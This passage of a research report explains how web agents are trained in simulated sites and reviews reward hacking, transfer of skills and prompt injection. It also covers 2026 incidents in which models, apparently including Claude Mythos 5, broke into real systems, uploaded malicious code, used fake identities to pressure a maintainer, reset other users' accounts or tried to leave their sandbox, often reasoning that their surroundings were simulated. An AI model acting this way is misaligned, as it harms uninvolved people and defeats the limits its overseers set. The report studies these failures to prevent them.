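The November 2025 paper and its replication both concern coding, and Anthropic doesn't say in its summary how many of the 80 environments involved websites. The closest evidence on web agents comes from the training of Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. Some of its tasks used simulated websites and applications whose flaws made the intended solution unavailable. The model sometimes tried to complete these tasks anyway by inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting other people's accounts, or bypassing logins and warnings. In one case, it bought a ticket with a colleague's card. In its reasoning,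 the model typically excused such actions on the grounds that the site was only simulated.

The behaviour was rare, occurring in about 0.025% of the model's training episodes. In the kinds of computer and website task that produced it, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late, so the reward doesn't seem to have strengthened it overall. With a weaker grader, it could have. For example, if the login on the lodging site failed and an agent got into another guest's account to book flat E, a grader that looked for the booking without checking whose it was would reward the break-in.

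Milder forms were more common. Across five Claude models, a classifier flagged 2.0 to 2.7% of episodes late in training because the model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. In Mythos 5, the most common argument, found in 42% of flagged episodes, was that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. This is true in many environments, since graders often check only the required result. But these rates didn't rise during training either, so Anthropic doubts that its current environments consistently encourage the habit.

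### Countermeasures

The most direct remedy is to close the loophole. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested already trained models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes to the environments cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, without lowering task success.

Fixing one loophole may leave others. The audit of command-line tasks often found several different exploits in the same task. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the shortcut that had previously taken over, and another took over only 10 or 20 updates later than the first had. After fixing a flaw, a builder therefore needs to test the environment for other exploits as well as confirm that the known one fails.

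A better judge also reduces reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with two different judges and compared each judge's scores with those of a panel of other judges. The weaker judge agreed with the panel 76 to 82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. Training with the weaker judge raised the training score sharply but the panel's score much less, while the two scores stayed close with the stronger judge. Builders can watch for reward hacking in the same way, by regularly scoring a sample of rollouts with a second grader that has no effect on training.

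Judges can also gather their own evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes ProRe, a system that carries out checks in the running application instead of only reading a record of the attempt. On the lodging site, such a judge would open the recommended flat and read its cancellation terms, so the agent could no longer earn the reward with a made-up comparison. Another system, WebRL, trains its reward model on the agent's recent attempts so that it keeps up with new behaviour. The survey still describes keeping a judge reliable during long training as an open problem.

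Instructions not to cheat are much less dependable. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven leading agents worked on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. At Prime Intellect, an instruction backfired. When the prompt told its smaller model not to write about metals, use of "silver" rose sharply after 41 updates instead of 64, perhaps because the instruction itself added metals to the model's input. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simply penalising detected cheating gave little protection, while including easier problems in training reduced cheating.

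Inoculation prompting gives a model permission to use the shortcut during training. The idea is that the model then has no rule to break, so it doesn't learn to break rules in general. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models exploited a loophole in nearly 100% of attempts while the prompt hinted that doing so would pass the test, and almost never once the researchers removed the hint. The models mostly cheated only when given the hint, but a model that always takes the shortcut gets no practice at the actual task. Golechha and colleagues got less clear results. Their model learned to cheat under every prompt they tried, and inoculation prompts produced the most misconduct on two of the tests.

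Anthropic also adds environments that teach a model how to respond when it can't complete a task honestly. These work like the impossible version of the Lisbon task, except that the model also loses the reward if it tries to get around the obstacle.

Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this kind and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them, but now thinks that leaving them out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the environments, because the released version was also trained with new penalties for unnecessary questions.

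In a later, better-controlled experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a larger set of alignment environments. They scored the models in simulated scenarios for biased reasoning, such as explaining away a clear prohibition, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy with more alignment environments about 2.8. The released model also improved on the midway copy, so the added environments account for only part of the drop from 5.2 to 2.8.

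That experiment measured how a model reasons about obstacles, not how often it hacks rewards. Anthropic separately reports evidence from its work with the deliberately mistrained model that such environments substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking.

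## What agents carry over to other sites and tasks

Transfer is improvement on sites or tasks that were not in training. An agent that has learned to book flats on the invented lodging site may also be able to move a booking to other dates there, even though it never practised that task. It may also do better on a second lodging site with a different calendar, on a real lodging site, or in accounting software. Simulated sites are worth building only if training on them produces transfer, because an agent that can only book invented flats has no practical use.

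Some studies use reinforcement learning, and others train a model to imitate successful rollouts, often from a stronger model. When the rollouts come from a stronger model, part of any gain comes from copying that model's knowledge, and the environment mainly filters out its mistakes.

Many of the tests are small. Suppose two equally good models each attempt *n* tasks once and succeed about half the time. In 95% of such comparisons, chance will separate their scores by less than about

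1.4 ÷ √*n*

The margin is 23 percentage points for 37 tasks, 8 points for 300 and 4 points for 1,167. It is narrower when success rates are close to 0 or 100%, or when researchers average several runs.

### Imitation on simulated sites

In their main experiment, Pandya and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 21,009 successful rollouts by the much larger GPT-5.4 across all twelve Echoverse environments. On new tasks in those environments, its average success rate rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. It matched or beat GPT-5.4 in mail, banking and search filters, but on the lodging site it improved from 20.5% to only 37.6%.

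The same model gained far less on real websites:

| Test on live sites | Connection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Hosted browser service | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| WebVoyager | Ordinary data centre | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Hosted browser service | 40.5% | 43.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Ordinary data centre | 29.5% | 37.2% |

All four scores rose, so some transfer is likely, but each gain is small enough, or nearly small enough, to be due to chance. Pandya and colleagues expected a small effect. The live tests mostly ask for information from public pages, while their environments train an agent to change records behind a login. The tests may therefore understate what carried over, but showing that would take tests with real accounts.

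They also report that adding the code-hosting environment to an earlier, smaller training mix raised success on the live GitHub site from 58.5% to 63.4%. Those percentages fit 24 and 26 successes out of 41 tasks, so the gain would be two tasks.

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* tested imitation learning on 97 of its AI-built website copies, training only on rollouts that passed their task's checking program. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena whose sites were not among the copies, Qwen3-4B improved from 7.9% to 13.9% and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved from 3.0% to 12.7%. These scores are consistent with a test of 165 tasks, which would mean Qwen3-4B solved 10 more tasks after training and the Llama model 16 more. The Llama model's gain is well outside the margin for chance, and Qwen3-4B's is near the edge of that margin.

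On 220 live tasks from Online-Mind2Web, training on the copied sites raised the Qwen model from 13.2% to 20.5% and the Llama model from 11.4% to 24.6%. Training the Llama model on a collection of existing datasets raised it to 24.1%, one task fewer. The paper attributes that result to overlap between the collection and the test. If so, the copied sites did as well without the overlap, but it is also possible that ordinary recorded data would have done nearly as well without it.

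Developers can also combine simulated and real sites. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Qwen3.5-9B by imitation on a mix of examples, 60% from live websites and 12.8% from six simulated ones. It reached 86.6% on WebVoyager and 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 71.5% and 43.4% for the Echoverse model. The comparison is loose because the training data and test procedures differ, and Pandya and colleagues warn against comparing the two. Still, it suggests that simulated sites alone left out much of what these live tests require.

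The Fara team uses simulated sites for actions it can't allow on real ones, such as sending an email or completing a booking. It partly credits the simulated data for a 29-point improvement over its previous model on Online-Mind2Web. But the team also changed the underlying model, the teacher and the graders, so the share due to the simulated sites is unknown.

### Reinforcement learning on simulated sites

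Pandya and colleagues trained their imitation model further with reinforcement learning in five of the environments. Its score on 125 held-out tasks from the same five sites rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, a gain of about 11 or 12 tasks. This gain is within the 12-point margin of error for a test of that size, and the experiment measures transfer to new tasks but not to new sites.

Kar and colleagues tested further from home. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger model's successful rollouts, then used reinforcement learning on generated sites. They repeated each experiment three times:

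| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New generated sites | 56.9% | 70.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| DeepShop (live shopping tasks) | 24.1% | 34.2% |
| WebTailBench (less common live tasks) | 21.8% | 33.5% |

The average gain on live sites was 10.8 points, not much below the 13.7 points on new generated sites. At all three model sizes tested, reinforcement learning improved Online-Mind2Web scores more than imitation alone did. The team chose which skills the generated sites would simulate by analysing attempts at that benchmark's tasks. But the gains on the other two live tests were about as large, so tailoring to one benchmark doesn't explain the result.

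The trained model also made better use of extra steps. Raising the limit from 15 to 30 steps increased its success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 32.6% to 39.2%, while the original model barely benefited. The trained model's ability to locate a named element on the screen hardly changed, so the improvement that carried over was mostly a better sense of what to do next.

*WebHarbor* has the closest comparison between simulated and real training sites. Other researchers had trained a 4-billion-parameter model by imitation, then applied reinforcement learning on 704 live websites to produce OpenWebRL-4B. *WebHarbor* started from the same imitation-trained model but applied reinforcement learning on 123 simulated sites, with the same algorithm, the same kind of reward and a similar number of tasks.

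| Test | Starting model | Trained on live sites | Trained on simulated sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live) | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena, 226 tasks | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| WebHarbor's own test, 306 tasks | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |

Training on simulated sites worked at least as well as training on live ones in every row. The first two rows need some caution because the live-trained model's scores come from its own developers' paper, and the websites may have changed since. Most of the 123 training sites imitate sites in Online-Mind2Web, so this benchmark measures how well agents handle new tasks on familiar designs. WebVoyager is a stricter test because the team kept all 15 of its sites out of training.

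Training on simulated sites added 21 and 23 points to the starting model's scores on the two live tests, where a language model judges success, but only 2.7 and 0.9 points on the other two, where programs check the result. The training reward also came from a language model judging the agent's final answer, so the agent may have learned partly to give answers that such judges accept. The results on WebHarbor's own test fit this explanation, since the gain rises from 0.9 to 6 points when an AI judge replaces the program.

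Another possible explanation is that the agent had more practice for the live tests, which mostly ask for information, as do 65% of WebHarbor's tasks. Online-Mind2Web's judge is also a different model from the one that supplied the rewards, so the agent is unlikely to be relying on a trick that works on only one judge. Checking a sample of the live rollouts by hand would help to tell the two explanations apart.

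### Training on real websites

Bai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on live websites and tested it on 1,167 tasks, each on a different website excluded from training. Its success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9%, a gain about four times the margin of error. This is by far the broadest test of unseen sites covered here.

The team's method, which it calls reinforcement learning, amounts to repeatedly training the model to imitate its own successes. The gain can't come from copying a stronger model, because none demonstrated the tasks.

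The team changed the training one feature at a time and reported the best test score from each run:

| Training | Best score |
|---|---|
| Half the subject areas removed, mostly medium and hard tasks | 31.0% |
| All subject areas, mostly medium and hard tasks | 34.5% |
| Easy tasks only | 36.9% |
| Tasks drawn at random, about 80% of them easy | 38.2% |
| The same, with fewer steps allowed per attempt | 42.9% |

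Training on easy tasks worked better than training on the harder mix, probably because the easy tasks covered many more websites. The harder mix reused a smaller set of tasks, and performance began to fall after about 36,000 rollouts. Reducing the number of steps allowed in training improved performance more than any other single change, so the training method can matter as much as the environment.

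All these figures are somewhat too high because the best checkpoint in each run was chosen by its test score. The largest gains are too big to be explained by this selection, but the 1.3-point difference between the third and fourth rows could easily be chance.

### Whether deeper copies transfer better

Pandya and colleagues make the stronger claim that training on a poor copy can be worse than no training. They built a shallow and a deep environment on the subject of each of two live sites, the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI model host Hugging Face. They used imitation learning to train one model on the two shallow environments and another on the two deep ones, then tested both models on the live sites.

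| Live site | Starting model | Shallow training | Deep training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

The Hugging Face test had 37 tasks, so the deep model solved about six more than the starting model. Allrecipes had a few dozen tasks, so a five-point change there is about two tasks. None of these differences is larger than chance could produce. Pandya and colleagues present the result only as evidence that shallow training can do harm, not as a measure of how much depth helps, but two recipe tasks are weak evidence even for that.

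The experiment also confounds depth with task length. The shallow environments had short, self-contained tasks, while the deep ones had tasks in which early steps changed what was possible later. After deep training, the model ran out of steps on 9 of the 37 Hugging Face tasks rather than 15. Practice with longer tasks might have taught it to avoid loops regardless of how realistically the site behaved. Longer rollouts also contain more actions to learn from. A fairer test would use the same short tasks on both versions of the site.

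Kar and colleagues' results count against the general claim that shallow sites do harm. Their generated sites have no server or database and keep changes only in the browser, so they would not count as deep under Pandya and colleagues' definition. Yet training on thousands of them improved success on all three live benchmarks. Depth may still be essential for tasks such as a refund that depends on an earlier booking, but neither study tested such tasks on a live site.

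### Practising a single control

The date-picker and search-filter environments give a clearer view of what carries over. Pandya and colleagues trained separate models by imitation on date pickers, on filters and on both, then tested them on familiar designs and on types of control that they had kept out of training:

| Test | Starting model | Date pickers only | Filters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
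| Familiar date pickers | 60.0% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 83.5% |
| Unseen date pickers | 34.0% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| Familiar filters | 76.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Unseen filters | 62.8% | 82.1% | 84.1% | 84.8% |

The gains on unseen designs are large, and Pandya and colleagues conclude that the models learned a rule instead of memorising a layout. But the model trained only on filters improved almost as much on unseen date pickers as the one trained on date pickers. The difference is 3.3 percentage points, or five tasks if the test had 150 tasks, a total that fits the percentages.

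Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from something more general than skill with a calendar. The starting model had been trained on only enough rollouts to learn the format of browser actions, so perhaps any set of successful rollouts would have helped. Training another model on the same number of rollouts from the mail environment would test this.

The score on Online-Mind2Web also rose after training on both controls, from 29.5% to 34.3%, but this gain of about 14 tasks out of 300 could be due to chance. Unseen date pickers remained difficult for the specially trained models, the best of which succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with 94.7% for GPT-5.4. Training on a hundred other calendars may therefore not be enough to make an agent select dates reliably on the lodging site.

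### More rollouts or more sites

A builder with money left over can collect more rollouts on existing sites or build new sites. When Pandya and colleagues increased the number of rollouts from 6,400 to about 20,000 without adding sites, average success in simulation kept rising. On live sites, the WebVoyager score barely changed, from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. The drop could be chance, but the live-site results show no sign of further improvement. When they added environments instead, the WebVoyager score was highest with the full set.

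*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* also found that success on both WebArena-Lite and live tasks generally rose with the number of copied sites. But each new site added roughly 50 tasks, so the effect of more sites is hard to separate from the effect of more tasks.

Bai and colleagues' experiment partly avoids this problem. Removing half the subject areas still left about 150,000 tasks, far more than the 36,000 rollouts collected, so most of the training was on distinct tasks. But both versions used the harder mix, which repeats many of its harder tasks, and the smaller pool probably increased that repetition. The best score was 3.5 points lower with fewer subjects, which is slightly less than the margin for a single comparison but agrees with the other two studies.

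The evidence therefore favours training on varied sites, although it doesn't show how different a new site has to be to help. A second lodging site with the same calendar and checkout would probably add less than a banking site. Varied environments are also becoming easier to build. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes a framework in which AI agents write the setup scripts that turn existing software, from image editors to company systems, into training environments.

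### Transfer between different kinds of environment

The largest model in these studies learned through software tools instead of a browser. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks from their simulated customer-support desk. After one pass through the tasks, success on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. The model also improved on outside tests:

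| Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calling several software functions at once (BFCL Parallel) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Retail customer service (τ²-bench) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Long tasks across 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The retail test resembles the training, since both involve customers, orders and shop policies. Toolathlon is much less similar, with 108 tasks that include grading university assignments and managing servers. The number of tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19, so it became more reliable as well as better on average.

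Mehta and colleagues attribute the gains to their environment's realism, varied tasks and expert-written checklists. They didn't train a comparison model on a simpler or less realistic version, so the gains could also come from practising long tool-using tasks of any kind. Their employer, Surge AI, sells such environments, so it has an interest in the first explanation.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found much less transfer. They trained small models by reinforcement learning in one of five text-based environments and tested them in all five. The table shows the changes for a 7-billion-parameter model, in percentage points:

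| Trained on | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (a simulated shop) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions answered with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points in the environments it had trained on and 3.4 points in others. Transfer was much better between related environments. For example, training on SearchQA raised success in the simulated shop from 28.6% to 47.1%, apparently because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request.

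Training on BabyAI instead reduced success in the shop from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's listing the valid actions at every step, which made the agent depend on a list that the other environments lack. That is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because a smaller model with the same training improved in the shop from 15.3% to 28.4%.

Learning a second environment rarely reduced performance on the first. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% in the shop and 86.3% after training on TextCraft. Mixing all five environments in training also worked well. A developer may therefore not need to start again to add a new type of site, although training on all five in sequence caused forgetting in some orders.

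These five environments differ more from one another than websites do, since each has its own commands, while a browser agent clicks and types on every site. This probably partly explains why transfer was larger in the web studies. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their very small agent improved on three outside benchmarks, with the largest gains on the two that most resembled its training sites.

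### Which claims survive

Simulated practice can improve small models on websites they have never visited, including live ones. Several groups found this with different models and methods, though the gains range from a few points to more than 20, and the largest figures depend on language-model judges. Training on more varied sites also helps more than adding rollouts, but the size of the benefit is less certain. It is plausible but unproven that skills learned on deeper copies of websites transfer better.

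Nearly all these results come from teams testing their own environments, and most of the trained models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Leading models already perform much better. On WebHarbor's test, GPT-6 Astra passes 86.7% of the tasks by the programs' checks, while the specially trained 4-billion-parameter model passes 30.0%. A model that can already operate the calendar and checkout has little to gain from practising them. The builder of the lodging site would need much harder tasks to train such a model, and these studies offer little evidence of how well practice on those tasks would transfer.

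## When deployment contains something the training left out

An agent can do well on unfamiliar websites on average and still fail at something its training never included. Suppose the builder of the invented lodging site sometimes has another guest take flat E during checkout, but never makes a page time out after payment. In deployment, the agent pays for flat E and the confirmation page times out. It tries again, and the site shows a message that flat E is no longer available, because the agent has just booked it. In training, that message always meant that another guest had taken the flat, so the agent books flat F, the next cheapest. The user has now paid €549 for two flats for the same nights.

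No grader made a mistake here. The agent learned the right response to one situation and used it in another that looked the same.

### How an omission becomes an assumption

Training pushes a model to raise its average reward over the situations in its environments:

average reward = Σ *p*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of rollouts that contain situation *i*, and *R*ᵢ is the average reward the agent earns in it. If a situation never occurs in training, its share is zero, so its term disappears and no update depends on what the agent would do there. The agent's behaviour there can still change, because the same weights produce its actions in every situation. The change depends on how the model generalises from the situations it met.

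This idea comes from research on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not teach the agent which goal was intended. Placing the coin elsewhere in even a few percent of the training levels made the failure much less common.

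Simulated websites also have constants like this. If every task has a solution, an agent that never gives up gets as much reward as one that would stop at a real obstacle. If a reset undoes every purchase, training doesn't teach the agent that some purchases are final. And if the builder wrote all the text on the site, obeying instructions found on a page never does harm.

An omission can also train away a good habit. Suppose all eight attempts at the Lisbon task succeed, and four of them then open the list of bookings to check that the payment went through. Payments never fail on the training site, so the check changes nothing. If each step lowers the reward by 0.01 and the check takes two steps, the attempts that include it score 0.02 lower than the others. Their rewards are 0.01 below the group's average, and the others' are 0.01 above it. Standard GRPO divides these differences by the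 group's standard deviation, which is also 0.01 here, so they become −1 and +1. Training then discourages checking as strongly as it would discourage failure in a group where half the attempts fail.

Many omissions do no harm, because the model can infer what to do. Amazon AGI Lab often saw a model improve on its internal web tests after extra training on mathematics and coding problems alone. In one example, a model with this training inferred that customer reviews were probably in a submenu of the marketing section, while a model without it tended to scroll repeatedly and give up. Such reasoning helps most when the agent detects that something is unfamiliar, so it probably helps less in the timeout example, where the agent sees a familiar message.

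### How small omissions add up

Suppose a builder leaves out five conditions, each of which occurs independently in 3% of real sessions. The share of sessions with at least one of them is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

If the agent succeeds in 90% of ordinary sessions and 30% of those that contain at least one of the five things missing from training, its overall success rate is about 82%. A test in an environment with the same five omissions would still show 90%. Someone who uses the agent 20 times has a 95% chance of encountering at least one of the missing things.

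The conditions may not be independent. A badly run website might have slow pages, pop-ups and expiring sessions together, so fewer sessions would be affected but each would be harder. If all five conditions always occurred together, they would affect only 3% of sessions. Success rates also count a missed booking and a double payment equally, although the user can usually fix a missed booking by trying again.

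### Faults and pop-ups

Amazon AGI Lab warns that an agent trained in an environment that is too simple, such as one with buttons that do nothing, learns a "happy path" and fails as soon as it encounters real-world noise. Builders can also remove noise by accident, for example by using software that waits for each page to finish loading.

In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) introduced network errors, server faults and unexpected changes into three existing web tests, WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL. Success rates dropped significantly on all three. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024), Zhang, Yu and Yang showed agents deceptive pop-ups that people would normally recognise and ignore. The agents clicked on them 86% of the time on average, and task success fell by 47%.

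These pop-ups were designed to attract clicks, so an ordinary newsletter pop-up should do less damage. Both studies tested finished agents without comparing versions trained with and without faults, so they show that agents handle interruptions badly, but not how much of the weakness comes from a lack of practice during training. Such a comparison would be easy to run on a simulated site, because the builder can switch the same fault on or off for the same tasks.

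### Instructions hidden in web pages

A listing on the lodging site might contain text telling AI agents to book it, perhaps in white letters on a white background. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which instructions the model should follow.

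AI companies now train browser agents to resist prompt injection. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025), Anthropic described embedding hostile instructions in simulated web content and rewarding the model for recognising and refusing them. It reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 1% of the time in its tests, and called this a meaningful remaining risk. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection* (2025) described using reinforcement learning both to train a model that writes attacks and to train the browsing agent against the attacks that worked. OpenAI doesn't expect to ever solve the problem completely.

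A fixed list of hostile listings would prepare an agent poorly, because an attacker can look for wording that the list omits. A successful attack also quickly becomes more common as other attackers copy it, whereas slow pages appear at the same rate whether or not the agent can handle them. The 3% in the calculation above would therefore be a poor estimate of this risk, and the hostile listings used in training need regular replacement, unlike the examples of slow pages.

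### Four security tests that reached real systems

The assumptions that every task has a solution and that no action does lasting harm both mattered in a series of incidents in 2026. The incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, not in training environments for web agents. The models had instructions to break into a computer, which a booking agent never has, and they ran without the safeguards of released products. Still, these incidents are the best-documented cases of agents treating the real internet as a simulation.

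In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four such incidents. In each, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target computer in an exercise built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts defined which systems were part of the exercise. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

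The four models went wrong in different ways:

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated |
| Internal research model | It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica and broke into an outside system, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
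| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised a real company as real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on those statements. Its September assessment identifies two faults in the models themselves. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, which means continuing with a task even when this could do harm.

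Much of the evidence comes from rerunning the models from points in the original record with small changes. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been chance, since it carried on in most reruns.

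Anthropic also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the run. This comparison is less conclusive because the fresh copies had not seen the earlier context, which included the false statement about internet access.

Anthropic suggests that training could have contributed: many of its training environments are simulations, so a model may conclude that it is in one whenever it is unsure. This would sometimes be reasonable. Suppose 99% of a model's past work took place in simulations, and it now sees something that is 20 times as likely on the real internet. The odds in favour of a simulation drop from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, which still makes a simulation 83% likely. But that leaves a 17% chance that an attack would hit a real company, which is far too large a risk.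 A training mix made up mostly of simulations could therefore explain the model's wrong belief, but not its willingness to act on it.

### The UK test and its follow-up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of these attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

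Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the problem in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), so it was not rare under the test conditions.

A mistake in some prompts had made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage this kind of rule-breaking. But it also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, so apparent impossibility was at most part of the cause.

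Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined what the model would do with better information. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the situation.

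After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 statements added. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. A builder who wants to know whether an agent will respect a limit therefore has to watch it work, because it may answer questions about the limit correctly and still break it during a task.

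When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, the models often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 34% of answers, the model argued that the exercise must be solvable, so the route it had found must be part of the exercise. An agent could pick up this assumption from training in which every task has a solution, although the answers alone can't show where the models got it. The researchers observed no equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it worked, without any new evidence.

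Both organisations then built larger simulated tests:

| Model | Severely harmful act in a security exercise (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave its sandbox in software and data tasks (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

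The middle column is the most relevant to office agents. Its tasks came from ordinary software engineering, data work and systems administration, and a model could complete them only by testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, the closed computing environment it worked in. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are weak evidence of how models behave in everyday use. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

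The newer Claude models did better, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether this was because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs that AISI might be testing its alignment, while the newer models did so far more often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may instead have done worse because it recognised the simulation. It attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated, correctly, that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might act differently on the real internet.

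METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with an initial eight weeks of access. When AISI published its findings in October, it was also giving METR its transcripts for a separate review.

### Whether training was to blame

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms of it fell from 3.4% of episodes to 2.0% during Mythos 5's training. But the copy of Mythos 5 that was trained with additional alignment environments scored lower on severe biased reasoning than the released model, and the newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, score lower still.

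Both findings could arise because ordinary environments rarely contain situations where stopping is the only right answer. Training in them would then neither consistently reward biased reasoning nor do much to remove it. Adding such situations would reduce biased reasoning. This is a guess, because the added environments taught several kinds of boundary at once and Anthropic hasn't reported which of them made the difference.

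Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training played a more active part. A model that reasons its way to accepting a shortcut completes more tasks, so training may favour models whose reasoning reaches convenient conclusions. Anthropic's falling rates are evidence against a simple version of this theory but don't rule it out, because Anthropic's classifier measured mild cases, and their frequency didn't reliably predict how badly a model behaved in the later tests. AISI also acknowledges that it doesn't know enough about the training to settle the question.

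Impossible tasks in training can make an agent better or worse, depending on what their graders reward. Anthropic has found that environments in which a model can cheat, or can succeed only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. An impossible booking task does harm if its grader accepts an invented confirmation number, but it can teach restraint if the grader rewards only an honest report that no flat is available.

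### Adding what was missing

The builder can fix the timeout problem by adding the missing fault and keeping the rival guest, so that either one can cause the message about flat E. If each causes half of the messages, an agent that immediately books flat F is right half the time, while one that first checks the list of bookings can be right every time. Checking now raises the average reward by 0.5, far more than the 0.02 penalty for the extra steps. The grader has to fail any attempt that leaves two bookings, or the agent will have no reason to check.

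Varied layouts and data make it harder for an agent to rely on coincidental patterns in the training sites, although practice on many date pickers did not make a model reliable on new types. A builder should also vary anything that reveals a site to be artificial, such as an empty inbox or the same invented user in every task, because the agent may otherwise learn to be careful only where it sees that sign. Models already use weak clues. In 12% of the answers that Järviniemi and colleagues collected, models treated a date in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, even though it was 2026.

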